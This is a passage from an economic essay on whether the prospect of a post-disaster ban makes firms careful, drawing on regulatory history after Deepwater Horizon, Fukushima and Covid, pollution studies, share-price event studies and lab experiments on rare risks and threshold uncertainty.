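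A member of Congress who took no campaign money from corporations was 5.7 points more likely to vote for regulation after a disaster, and each extra tenth of a member's funds that came from corporations cut that likelihood by about 7.5 points. Public attention faded quickly. Congressional hearings mentioned Three Mile Island 52 times in the Congress sitting at the time of the accident and three times in the Congress eight years later.

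These results understate the response somewhat, because Kahn used an environmental group's list of contested votes, which leaves out most measures that nearly everyone supported. The House passed its oil spill bill after the Exxon Valdez by 375 votes to 5. But a ban would appear among the contested votes, and the record there is discouraging for anyone relying on a ban. In November 1979 the House rejected a six-month halt to new permits for building reactors by 254 votes to 135, although the halt would have affected at most eight plants and the regulator had already paused permits.

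### Rules that tighten and then loosen

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, describes a cycle in financial regulation that he calls the "Regulatory Sine Curve". In a crash, angry voters briefly overcome the industry's resistance and legislators pass strict laws. When the public loses interest, the industry quietly lobbies to weaken those laws. Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, argues that this happens because banks are few, rich and cohesive, while investors are scattered and politicians have a reason to organise them only in a crisis.

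*The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) traces the cycle back to 1720, when South Sea Company shares collapsed and Parliament banned joint-stock companies without a royal charter. That ban lasted until the Industrial Revolution, when railways needed to raise large sums. The American laws that followed the crash of 1929 survived largely intact for about half a century. Coffee estimates that Congress and regulators began to cut back the Dodd-Frank Act within a few years at most. Regulators never adopted its planned limits on bankers' bonuses.

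Coffee thinks the laws of the 1930s may have lasted longer because the crash of 1929 had more vivid villains, whose conduct matched what the laws prohibited. Few voters have strong feelings about how much capital a bank should hold. He also notes that Europe was slower to regulate after 2008 and slower to relax the rules, because no single election can change control of the whole European Union.

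Other legal scholars argue, by contrast, that the American system makes hasty laws so hard to repeal that each crisis adds another layer of law. The two views are partly compatible, since a statute can remain law while officials weaken the rules that implement it.

A firm stands to lose less from a new rule if it expects the rule to be rolled back sooner. Suppose a rule costs a firm $10 billion a year, and the firm discounts future costs at 5 percent a year. The present value of those costs is about $183 billion if the firm expects the rule to last fifty years, but about $43 billion if it expects to lobby the rule away after five.

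### The oil companies' spill plans

On 20 April 2010 an oil well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, and the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers. More than four million barrels of oil escaped before BP capped the well in July.

After the Exxon Valdez spill, Congress required oil companies to plan for large spills. In June 2010 a House committee compared the plans of the five largest companies. The same consulting firm had written all five, and four discussed how to protect walruses, which do not live in the Gulf (Waxman, 2010, *Opening Statement of Rep. Henry A. Waxman*). BP's and ExxonMobil's plans had identical wording on what to do if a well could not be shut off. BP's plan claimed it could handle 250,000 barrels a day, several times what was then leaking. All five companies relied on the same contractor for equipment. Senator Markey's office (2010)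 added that two of the other plans gave the same telephone number as BP's for an expert who had long been dead.

Waxman and Markey were Democrats who wanted new laws, but the plans were hard to dispute. The plans are strong evidence that nobody had thought carefully about a deepwater blowout or the political reaction to one. A company that feared an industry-wide halt would have wanted to know whether its rivals could stop a leak, and would have found that they knew no more than it did about how to stop one.

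The rivals tried to separate their reputations from BP's. ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, told the committee, "We would not have drilled the way they did" (Los Angeles Times' *Gulf oil spill* (2010)). But the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama appointed, concluded in January 2011 that the mistakes of BP and its contractors "place in doubt the safety culture of the entire industry".

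### The deepwater drilling halt

In late May 2010 the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. The halt covered 33 operations (Daly 2010, *Ban lifted; uncertainties still face Gulf*), nearly all on wells unconnected to BP's accident. A federal judge blocked the halt in June, and the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, issued a revised version on 12 July. He lifted it on 12 October, about seven weeks early (JURIST 2010, *US government lifts deepwater drilling moratorium*).

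Salazar gave his reasons for ending the suspension in the Interior Department's *Termination of the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities*. Officials had issued new rules on well design, equipment tests and safety management. BP had permanently sealed its well in September, which freed ships and equipment for any new spill. The major oil companies had also promised $1 billion for a system to contain future blowouts, a precaution they could have taken before the accident. Operators could resume drilling once they showed they could get containment equipment promptly and their chief executives certified that they had followed the rules.

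Salazar was also under pressure to end the halt. Thousands of people on the Gulf coast depended on drilling, and Mary Landrieu, a Democratic senator from Louisiana, was blocking Obama's choice of budget director in protest. She continued after Salazar's announcement because she wanted faster permits (The Washington Times (2010)). The commission thought the country could not realistically give up offshore oil in the near future.

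In practice the halt lasted longer than the order. AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists, reported that the government had still not approved any new deepwater permits in February 2011 and that companies were moving rigs abroad. The government approved the first one at the end of that month.

Even so, the halt cost far less than the accident. A deepwater rig then cost roughly $500,000 a day to hire, so 33 idle rigs would have cost the whole industry a little over $2 billion between late May and mid-October. BP's bill for clean-up, fines and damages eventually passed $65 billion, so an oil company had far more reason to fear causing a spill than to fear a ban after another company's spill.

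### What remained of the drilling rules

Congress passed no law to make drilling safer. The House approved a bill in 2010, but the Senate never took it up (HuffPost). Two years after the explosion, former members of the commission gave Congress a D for its response and the industry a C+ (Los Angeles Times, *Congress falls short on oil spill safety, panel says*, 2012). A year later, they judged that drilling had become safer anyway (Efstathiou, *Panel Report Card*).

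The Interior Department made the lasting changes, and it could also undo them. In 2016 it issued a detailed rule on well control and blowout preventers, the stacks of valves meant to seal a well in an emergency. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule*, the Trump administration loosened the rule in 2019, the Biden administration revised it in 2023, and the second Trump administration proposed relaxing it again in February 2026. These latest changes are small. For example, operators would have 120 days instead of 90 to begin investigating a failed blowout preventer.

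After the spill the department had also split up its offshore agency, to separate the officials who enforced safety from those who leased the seabed and collected revenue. In July 2026 it put leasing and safety back together. The department maintains in *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* that the companies' failures caused the disaster, not the structure of the old agency, and that all its safety reforms remain in force. Officials who had examined the old agency after the spill opposed the merger (Stevenson (2026), in *‘Exceedingly reckless’: Deepwater Horizon vets slam Trump offshore overhaul*). The merger is a retreat like the one Coffee describes in finance, but much slower and shallower.

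### Germany after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck Japan, and three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant melted down. Germany had no comparable earthquakes or tsunamis, but within days Chancellor Angela Merkel ordered the country's oldest reactors to shut down for three months. They never restarted. In June parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close all the rest by the end of 2022. After Russia cut gas supplies to Germany, the government kept the last three running until 15 April 2023.

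Germany's decision to close its reactors after Fukushima followed decades of opposition to nuclear power. Germans had campaigned against it since the 1970s, and the Green Party grew partly out of that movement. In 2002 a government that included the Greens passed a law to phase out reactors. Merkel's coalition extended the reactors' lives in autumn 2010, against large protests, so after Fukushima it could largely return to the earlier plan. It also faced an important state election in the same month as the accident, which brought the Greens to power in that state. Germany could replace the lost electricity, about a fifth of its supply, with coal, gas, imports and fast-growing wind and solar power.

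Most other countries kept their reactors. France, which got about three-quarters of its electricity from them, carried out safety checks and added emergency equipment. The American regulator approved two new reactors in Georgia in February 2012. Switzerland decided not to replace its reactors but let the existing ones keep running. Japan had no reactors running for almost two years from September 2013, then restarted some under stricter rules. By the end of 2024 it had restarted 14 of the 54 reactors it had before the accident.

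All these governments were responding to the same accident, so its severity cannot explain why their responses differed. A German utility could have run its plants perfectly and still lost them. The constitutional court did rule in 2016 that the companies deserved some compensation, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion.

### Research on dangerous viruses after Covid

Covid has killed more than seven million people by official counts, and probably several times as many in total. People still dispute whether the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, the Chinese city where the outbreak began.

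The United States had acted more quickly after much smaller scares. In 2014 government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples, but nobody fell ill. That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza and two dangerous coronaviruses more harmful or more contagious. It lifted the halt in December 2017 and began to review such projects individually.

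After Covid, the US government initially sanctioned particular organisations, cutting off the Wuhan laboratory and EcoHealth Alliance, the American group that had passed federal money to the laboratory. Florida banned the riskiest experiments in 2023. The Biden administration published wider rules in May 2024, but on 5 May 2025, the day before they took effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace them. His order ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and certain other countries, and paused it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. Officials suspended dozens of projects that summer, and researchers complained that the definition of dangerous research was too vague. The order gave officials 120 days to write the new policy, but they missed the September deadline.

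The most serious federal restriction came more than five years after the outbreak, and it did not apply to laboratories without federal funding. If the virus came from a laboratory, this was a mild response to one of the deadliest accidents in history.

### Why some responses were stronger

| | Visible culprit | Feasible substitute | Organised opponents | Measure already drafted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
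| Oil tankers, United States, 1989 | Exxon | Tankers with double hulls | Environmental groups and coastal states | Liability bills, deadlocked since 1975 | Lasting law in 1990, no ban |
| Deepwater drilling, United States, 2010 | BP | None soon | National groups, but few in the Gulf states | No | Halt of months, then rules that officials could loosen |
| Nuclear power, Germany, 2011 | None in Germany | Coal, gas, imports and renewables | A national movement and a party | Phase-out law of 2002 | Permanent closure |
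| Virus research, United States, after 2020 | Disputed | Partial | Scattered, and divided by party | Several competing proposals | Late, partial pause |

A visible culprit seems to matter less than one would expect. It helped to produce a strict law after the Exxon Valdez spill, but BP was just as visible after Deepwater Horizon and Congress passed no such law. Germany closed its reactors without a visible culprit. Whether the hazardous activity has substitutes and opponents seems to matter more. California, for example, has issued no new offshore oil leases in its own waters since a blowout near Santa Barbara in 1969, because its coast had wealthy residents and tourism to protect and could do without the drilling, whereas Louisiana could not.

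This pattern comes from four cases, and anyone choosing explanations for them already knows how they ended. It is still more useful to a manager than the size of the disaster, which predicts the response poorly. Covid killed far more people than the other three disasters combined, but governments responded to it least coherently.

### What a firm could reasonably have expected

Managers had enough information to roughly forecast how governments would respond to a disaster. An oil executive in 2009 could have expected a large spill to bring heavy liability for the company responsible and some new rules for everyone, with a lasting ban only where the local economy did not need the oil. German utilities had more reason to worry, because their country had already decided once to close their nuclear plants. They spent 2010 arguing for longer operating lives, and an accident anywhere could revive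 the law requiring the closures.

A firm that read this record would lower its estimate of b for a permanent ban, but not to zero. The firm in the earlier example had $500 billion of future profit at stake and a precaution that cut the chance of a catastrophe by half a percentage point. With a 40 percent chance of a permanent ban, the precaution was worth $1 billion to it. If its managers now expect a 5 percent chance of a permanent ban and a 25 percent chance of a six-month halt that would cost $10 billion, the expected loss after a catastrophe is $27.5 billion and the precaution is worth about $140 million. About 90 percent of that value comes from the small chance of a permanent ban, which is also the hardest number for managers to estimate and the easiest to ignore. The probabilities in this example are invented, because nobody has counted how often disasters lead to bans across industries.

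## Statistical studies of firms and share prices

Catastrophes are rare, so economists testing whether firms behave better under a threat of regulation have had to study something more common, usually factories' routine releases of toxic chemicals. Neighbours can smell these releases, inspectors can measure them, and managers can easily picture a campaign against them. The deterrence claim, by contrast, is about a disaster that may never happen and rules that nobody has drafted. A company might well clean up its chimneys because of a local campaign and still ignore a one-in-a-thousand chance of an explosion, so evidence that the threat of regulation reduces pollution is only weak evidence that it helps prevent catastrophes.

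Most of the American studies use the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of the chemicals that sizeable factories release each year. Congress created it in the right-to-know law that followed Bhopal. The government published the first reports, which covered 1987, in June 1989.

### Campaigners and toxic releases

Maxwell and colleagues tested their model of pre-emptive self-regulation on 17 toxic chemicals. Total American releases of these chemicals fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992, although the economists say no regulation required the reduction. For each state and year, they divided the weight of chemicals released by the value of goods shipped by the seven industries that released most of them. The average was about 0.36 pounds per $1,000 of goods.

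One study had no direct measure of how likely companies thought a new law was, so it used the number of members of two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, per thousand residents. In its model, consumers who are already organised can campaign more cheaply, so firms in states with many members should restrain themselves more.

Pollution may also affect membership, for example if people who care about clean air move to clean states. To allow for this, the economists used the membership predicted by each state's education levels, voting record and other characteristics. Each extra member per thousand residents was associated with about 0.018 fewer pounds of releases per $1,000 of goods, or 5 percent of the average. That is a small effect, since the average state had only 2.2 members per thousand and one more would be a large increase. Releases also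 fell by about 0.033 pounds per $1,000 each year, whatever the membership, so something was reducing pollution in all states and mattered more than the strength of local campaigners.

Conservation group membership is also a loose measure of the threat of regulation, so the result fits the theory but would fit several other explanations too. States with many conservationists may have stricter inspectors, more demanding customers or more residents willing to sue, and Maxwell and colleagues accept that their measure may partly reflect how strictly officials enforced existing federal rules. Their method also assumes that education and voting affect pollution only through membership, which is doubtful if well-educated states attract cleaner factories.

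Montana was the only state where releases per dollar of goods did not fall. The economists suggest that campaigning was still too difficult in a state that Anaconda Copper had dominated for decades. Their model predicts that firms will do nothing where campaigning is that difficult, but a single state is weak evidence for it.

### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their releases of 17 chemicals voluntarily. It aimed to reduce national releases by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995, compared with 1988, which gave the 33/50 programme its name. The programme had no penalties for staying out or breaking a promise. The EPA eventually invited 10,167 firms, and 1,294 joined.

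Participants in the programme cut their releases of the chemicals by 59 percent between 1990 and 1996, but firms that did not join cut theirs by 43 percent, so most of the reduction would probably have happened anyway. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, concluded that the programme had attracted some of the worst polluters, but that the fall in their emissions between 1991 and 1995 came from an independent trend. An earlier study had attributed the reduction to the programme.

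A year later Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, reached the opposite conclusion. They studied 319 manufacturing firms from 1989 to 1995, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and controlled for changes that affected every firm in a given year. They estimated that joining the program reduced a firm's releases by more than 45 percent of participants' average releases in 1990. Between 70 and 85 percent of that effect came in the first year, 1992.

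A reduction that fast may mean that companies pledged cuts they had already planned. Innes and Sam tried to correct for this by estimating which firms were likely to join and adjusting for what those firms would have done anyway, but the correction depends on how accurate that estimate is. They found that participants had made smaller proportional cuts than other firms before the programme, so companies were probably not joining just to get credit for past cuts.

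Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, then compared factories that had made their own commitment with other factories owned by participating companies, 2,034 in all. Such comparisons were possible because a company counted as a participant even if only one of its factories made a commitment. They found that the commitment made no difference to releases. According to *Inducing pollution prevention adoption*, however, participants were 38 percent more likely than non-participants to adopt methods that prevent pollution, and those that adopted them cut their releases by about half. The dispute is unresolved after two decades, even though the programme had a clear target, a fixed starting date and compulsory reporting. Nobody has data nearly as good on precautions against catastrophes.

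The evidence on why companies joined is more useful for the deterrence claim. Innes and Sam found that a firm that had recently faced an enforcement action under the Clean Air Act was about 12 percentage points more likely to join. The EPA had said that joining would bring no relief from enforcement. Even so, by 1995 participants' factories received at least a quarter fewer inspections than they otherwise would have, and were 44 percent less likely to face an enforcement action. Firms in states with more Sierra Club members were also more likely to join, and a 10 percent rise in that membership was associated with roughly a 3 percent fall in releases.

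Both motives probably mattered, but the first is easier to understand. A recently inspected company knows what the next inspection could cost, without having to predict what Congress will do. Laws that made polluters strictly liable for damage were also associated with releases 25 to 30 percent lower, though this estimate was statistically weak.

### What industry codes changed

King and Lenox (*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, 2000) used the toxics inventory to check whether members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, had a better record than other firms. They followed 3,606 American chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They estimated how much toxic pollution a plant of a given size would normally release in each branch of the industry and each year, and rated each plant by how far it was above or below that level.

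Members were larger than other chemical firms, more dependent on chemicals and better known, judging by how many business students recognised their names. Such firms had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation, so the theory of a shared reputation correctly predicted who would join. But members also polluted more than similar firms and improved no faster after joining. In some calculations they improved more slowly, though the difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms. The whole industry cut its toxic releases by nearly half in this period. After 1990 firms outside the code began improving faster, while members continued at about their old pace.

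The code specified which management practices members should adopt but let them choose their own targets, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short. King and Lenox suspect that the deeper problem was that the code protected the industry's reputation. Fishermen who cheat on an agreement to limit their catch lose the fish, but a chemical company that ignores its promises may lose nothing as long as the public believes the industry has changed, and a trade association can influence that belief directly. King and Lenox also suggest that part of the result may have arisen because members reported their releases more honestly and so looked dirtier than they were.

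King later took a more favorable view. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* he described newer research that found members were more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste.

Accidents were too rare to reveal much about a single firm, so King and Lenox did not use them to judge performance. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), however, pooled the accident records of 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital, and estimated that membership of Responsible Care reduced their frequency by about two-thirds. In a companion paper that year, they found that members' plants released about 16 percent more toxic pollution than comparable non-member plants.

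These two results make sense together if members put their effort where outsiders would notice it. An explosion makes the news, while a steady release of solvent appears only in a government database. If so, the accident study is the best statistical support for the deterrence claim, because it suggests that companies worried about their common reputation ran safer plants. To separate the effect of joining the code from the kind of firm that joins, the economists used regulatory pressure over pollution, which pushed firms to join. They assumed that this pressure had no effect of its own on accidents, but a plant under such pressure may be run more carefully in every way. Another weakness is that the companies were responding to a disaster that had already happened.

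Whether a plant's promise to police itself changes anything seems to depend on the plant's record and on how closely regulators watch it. The EPA reduces penalties for companies that look for their own violations and report them. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2008), Toffel and Short found that plants that committed themselves to this self-policing had fewer of the abnormal events that release toxic pollution. The improvement came entirely from plants with clean records. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), the two found that plants were more likely to keep such promises when regulators often inspected them and their competitors, and less likely when they had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could not replace ordinary enforcement.

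This is a problem for anyone relying on the prospect of a ban to make firms careful before a regulator exists. Careful firms would probably take precautions anyway, and the firms most likely to cause a disaster respond least to that prospect.

### Felling trees before a rule applies

The red-cockaded woodpecker, an endangered bird of the south-eastern United States, nests in holes it makes in old living pines. Under the Endangered Species Act of 1973, a landowner whose trees attract a colony may have to leave them standing, along with much of the surrounding forest. One colony could cost an owner up to about $200,000 in lost timber. Owners can avoid this by cutting their pines young, because the birds do not nest in young trees.

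Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, tested whether forest owners felled trees early to avoid the Act's restrictions. They used records of more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina from 1984 to 1990. The same law applied to every plot, but plots close to existing woodpecker colonies were more likely to attract the birds. After allowing for other influences on when owners felled their trees, they found that owners closer to woodpeckers were more likely to cut, and cut younger trees. Distance from the colonies would have made no difference if owners did not think ahead.

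This is an unusually clean example of anticipatory adjustment. The owners had no woodpeckers yet and were not breaking any law, but they changed what they did because of a rule that might one day apply to them, and so destroyed the habitat the rule was meant to protect. The study also avoids the selection problem in company archives, because it covers ordinary owners and not only those who ended up in court.

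An invented example shows how a small chance of a severe restriction can lead an owner to fell timber early. Suppose a stand of pines is worth $100,000 today and will be worth $104,000 next year, while money in the bank earns 3 percent. The owner gains by waiting. Now suppose there is a 3 percent chance each year that woodpeckers will arrive and the resulting restriction will make 80 percent of the timber's value unusable. The expected value next year falls to about $101,500, less than the $103,000 the owner would have by felling now and banking the money.

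Announced bans create the same incentive when they exempt finished work. List, Margolis and Osgood (2006) studied land near Tucson, Arizona, that the government was considering as protected habitat for a small owl. They estimated that owners developed such land about a year earlier than they otherwise would have.

A disaster can lead people to act on the regulation they expect, even if no rule follows. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in December 2012, many Americans bought guns because they expected stricter gun laws. The Senate rejected the main proposals in April 2013. The economists Phillip Levine and Robin McKnight estimated in 2017 that people bought about 3 million extra guns, and that the added exposure to guns caused about 60 additional accidental deaths.

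The landowners could affect only whether the law applied to them, not whether Congress protected woodpeckers, and felling trees early was the cheapest way to avoid the restrictions. A company that expects a rival's accident to lead to a ban is in much the same position.

Officials can reduce the incentive to hurry. In 1995 the government began offering landowners in the North Carolina Sandhills "safe harbor" agreements, under which those who improved their land for woodpeckers would face no extra restrictions if more birds arrived. Officials could similarly promise a dangerous industry, before any disaster, that firms with good precautions would be spared further restrictions.

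### How an event study works

Researchers can use share prices to measure what a disaster costs firms that did not cause it. In an event study, they first estimate how a company's shares usually move with the market, often from about a year of daily prices. For example, a company's shares might normally fall 1.2 percent when the market falls 1 percent. If the market falls 1 percent on the day of an accident and the shares fall 4 percent, the extra fall of 2.8 percentage points is called the abnormal return. Researchers add up the abnormal returns over a few days and test whether the total is larger than the shares' ordinary random movements. If investors are sensible, the total is their estimate of how much the news reduced the company's future profits.

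The Deepwater Horizon explosion illustrates why researchers compare a firm's shares with the whole market. Between 20 April and the end of June 2010, ExxonMobil's shares fell by about 16 percent, but the American market fell by about 15 percent for reasons that had little to do with oil spills, so most of ExxonMobil's fall was probably not a penalty for BP's mistake. BP's shares fell by about half, as did those of Transocean, which owned the rig, and Anadarko, which owned a quarter of the well. Researchers also prefer a window of a few days to one of ten weeks, because less unrelated news affects prices in that time.

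Even a good event study cannot show why investors marked a company down, because new rules, lost customers, lawsuits and more expensive insurance all reduce profits. An insurance broker quoted by Barnett and King said that after Bhopal insurers had "an excuse to say no" to any business involving chemicals, including ones that posed no danger to the public. When a single disaster hits a whole industry on one day, falls in 47 companies' shares also can't be counted as 47 separate pieces of evidence, since one piece of bad news about the industry could have moved them all.

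### Losses across an industry

Blacconiere and Patten (1994) found that the shares of 47 chemical companies other than Union Carbide fell significantly after the Bhopal leak. Hill and Schneeweis (1983) found that shares in American electric utilities lost value after Three Mile Island, and that utilities with nuclear plants lost more. Bowen, Castanias and Daley (1983) also found that the accident hurt other utilities. Investors evidently believed that a disaster at one company would cost its competitors money.

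Smaller scandals can also lower rivals' share prices. Barnett and King cite a study in which one drug company's recall reduced the share prices of 50 rivals by about 1 percent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors' shareholders lost more than those of the company that had made the faulty cars. A careful firm sometimes gains customers from the firm at fault, but these investors thought the harm to the whole industry would be greater.

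Barnett and King used event studies to test Responsible Care. They collected 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, each of which injured or killed someone, and left out Bhopal because it was so extreme. The company responsible lost about 1 percent of its value in the following five days, and considerably more if an employee died. They then measured the effect on the value of other companies with chemical businesses, from a sample of 735. The harm to these companies grew after Bhopal and shrank after the industry adopted Responsible Care. Accidents at member companies also did less damage to the rest of the industry.

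The code seems to have protected the industry's reputation. The timing suggests this but doesn't prove it, because there was only one Bhopal and one code, and in the 1990s memories of Bhopal were also fading and the toxics inventory was giving investors better information about each company. If the code did protect the industry, it weakened deterrence, because a firm that expects to lose less from its rivals' accidents has less reason to press them to be careful. Members may have earned some of that protection if the code did cut accidents by two-thirds, but their pollution record suggests that investors were also taking some promises on trust.

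### Did better-prepared firms lose less?

After the Bhopal leak, share prices fell less at companies that had already told shareholders more about their environmental affairs. Blacconiere and Patten took this to mean that investors saw disclosure as a sign that a company was managing its exposure to future regulation. Heflin and Wallace (2017) found a similar pattern among oil companies after the Deepwater Horizon spill.

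If well-prepared firms' share prices reliably fell less after a catastrophe, the threat of regulatory backlash would be a much better incentive, because each firm would get some of the benefit of its own care. But both studies measured what companies had written, and a company can write that it is prepared when it is not, as the oil companies' spill plans for the Gulf of Mexico showed. A manager who learns from these studies that disclosure protects the share price may spend more on the annual report rather than on safety.

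Investors' judgments can change what managers do. Hamilton's study, as described by Maxwell and colleagues, found that companies listed in the government's first toxics inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day it was published in 1989. Konar and Cohen (1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most then cut their emissions more than others in their industries. This is some evidence that the financial loss led to better conduct, although the dirtiest companies may simply have had the easiest cuts to make. However, the loss had already happened when the companies made these cuts, and it concerned chemicals they released every day rather than a catastrophe.

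Share prices also give a rough idea of how likely investors think a ban is. If a disaster at one company takes 3 percent off the value of its rivals, and investors are thinking only of a ban that would destroy those rivals completely, they must put the chance of such a ban at about 3 percent. If part of the fall is due to lawsuits or insurance, their estimate is lower. For the firm with $500 billion of future profit and a precaution that cuts the chance of a catastrophe by half a percentage point, a 3 percent chance of a ban makes the precaution worth $75 million, compared with $1 billion when the chance was 40 percent. Investors can be badly wrong, as bank shareholders were during credit booms, but the effect of a rival's accident on a company's own shares is still a reasonable guide to how much its managers should fear a ban.

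## Experiments and surveys of managers

Share prices show what investors expect after a disaster. Researchers have studied how people respond to a danger beforehand by running experiments with small sums of money and by surveying managers.

### How people treat a rare loss

A manager deciding whether to pay for a precaution compares a small, certain cost with a large, unlikely one. In 2004, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students at the Technion, a university in Israel, choices of this kind in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. In one, students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10 percent chance of losing 32, with each point worth 2 cents. The gamble loses 3.2 points on average, so the sure loss is slightly better.

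Half the students read the odds on a screen, and 64 percent of those who faced this choice accepted the sure loss. The other half saw only two buttons, which they could press as often as they liked to see the outcomes before choosing one to play for money. Only 28 percent of them accepted the sure loss. Across six such choices, some of them about gains, students who learned the odds by experience acted as if rare events mattered less than they should, while those who read the odds acted as if rare events mattered more.

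Students typically pressed the buttons about 15 times, or roughly seven times per button. An outcome with a 10 percent chance fails to appear in seven presses almost half the time. All 12 students who saw the large loss less often than its odds implied took the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw it at least that often. Students also relied more on their latest results than on earlier ones.

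Critics replied that the students had judged sensibly from what they saw, but had seen too little. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people neglect rare events more than this sampling error explains. The dispute matters little for the deterrence claim, because managers also see too little. If a plant has a 1 percent chance of disaster each year, a manager who has run it for twenty years has an 82 percent chance of never having seen one. Years of rising house prices could have similarly reassured the bankers who bought second homes in 2005.

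Written odds might make a board more cautious, but the effect may wear off. In later experiments, people chose between losing 1 point for certain and taking a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20. Most chose the sure loss at first, but after seeing the results of fewer than five rounds they came to prefer the gamble. Similarly, a company that pays for a precaution every year will see nearly every year pass without an accident. The nuclear industry had grown confident in much the same way before Three Mile Island.

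Managers can weigh penalties sensibly when the penalties are spelled out. *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* presented hypothetical choices to environmental managers at businesses regulated under the Clean Water Act. The managers responded equally to larger fines and to more likely ones, as the expected-cost formula for a feared ban assumes. But when no legislature has drafted a ban, managers have to estimate its likelihood themselves.

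### Holding back together

A firm that takes the danger seriously still depends on what its rivals do. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied this problem with 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, who played a game in groups of ten without knowing that it was about the climate.

Each player could buy up to 20 chips for the group, ten at 10 cents and ten at €1, and every chip paid each member 5 cents. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Players could avoid this loss by buying 15 chips each, at a cost of €6 per player. Before buying, they announced non-binding pledges. In other versions of the game, players did not know the size of the loss, the number of chips needed to avoid it, or both.

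| What players did not know | Average group pledge (chips) | Average group purchase (chips) | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss (€10 to €20) | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Number of chips needed (100 to 200) | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Players who knew the target had good reason to keep their pledges. If the other nine had bought 135 chips, a player who bought none would save €6 but lose €15. When the target could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra €1 chip in that range cut the chance of the loss by only one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to the buyer. Every chip also paid each player 5 cents, so the buyer got 20 cents of benefit for €1, while the ten players together gained €2. This uncertainty was enough to bring back free-riding, and 82 percent of players who did not know the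 target bought fewer chips than they had pledged.

In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups cooperated when the range of possible targets was narrow and failed to cooperate when it was wide. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* summarizes such experiments and reports that an uncertain threshold is still better than none.

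Firms in a dangerous industry are very unsure how much care would prevent a catastrophe, and how bad an accident would have to be before a government imposed a ban. The experiment suggests that this uncertainty weakens cooperation much more than doubt about how costly the ban would be. Firms also have a harder task than the students, because a generous player could buy extra chips to cover for a selfish one, but one careless firm can cause a disaster however careful the others are. Even among the groups that knew everything, two failed because a single member bought far fewer chips than promised.

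Suter, Vossler and colleagues (2006), in *An Experimental Exploration of Voluntary Mechanisms to Reduce Nonpoint Source Water Pollution*, tested a regulator's threat to tax a whole group for its pollution. At Cornell University, 138 participants, who earned about $20 on average for an hour, played firms that polluted the same water. Most were in groups facing the threat. Each group had six members, and each member earned most by emitting 20 units. If the group's total was 72 units or less, nobody paid the tax. If it was higher, every member paid a tax on the group's pollution for the next three rounds, whoever had caused it, and then the group got another chance to avoid the tax.

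Cutting emissions from 20 units to 12 cost a player about 10 cents a round. Missing the target cost about 64 cents under the mildest tax, even if everyone then polluted as little as the theory predicted. Yet groups that could not talk met the target voluntarily in an average of only 1.5 of the 18 rounds under that tax, and 5.75 under a harsher one. A third tax rose with the amount by which the group exceeded the target, so players gained by cutting emissions even if nobody else did. Only one of the four groups facing it ever met the target. When groups facing the harsher tax could talk for up to five minutes before every fifth round, they met the target in an average of 17 of the 18 rounds. Only one of these groups ever missed the target, and one of its members had typed the wrong number.

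Most individuals did respond to the threat. In the first round under it, 58 of the 72 players who could not talk limited their pollution enough. But if each of six people has an 80 percent chance of doing their share, all six will do so only about a quarter of the time. Under the mildest tax, players also polluted more in later voluntary rounds, probably because they had seen others fail to limit their pollution. In the published version, *Voluntary-threat Approaches To Reduce Ambient Water Pollution*, Suter and colleagues (2010) concluded that the severity of the threatened tax and the chance to talk were critical.

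These students knew exactly what would trigger the tax, when it would start and how much it would cost. The threat of a ban after a catastrophe is much vaguer, so firms probably have an even greater need to talk to each other than the students did. Antitrust law makes it harder for competitors to talk, though the nuclear utilities managed to.

### What managers say they do

Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, asked whether a penalty against one firm makes others more careful. They picked eight cases that the EPA had announced in 2000, with punishments ranging from fines to prison, and telephoned the person responsible for environmental compliance at 233 firms in the same industries and areas.

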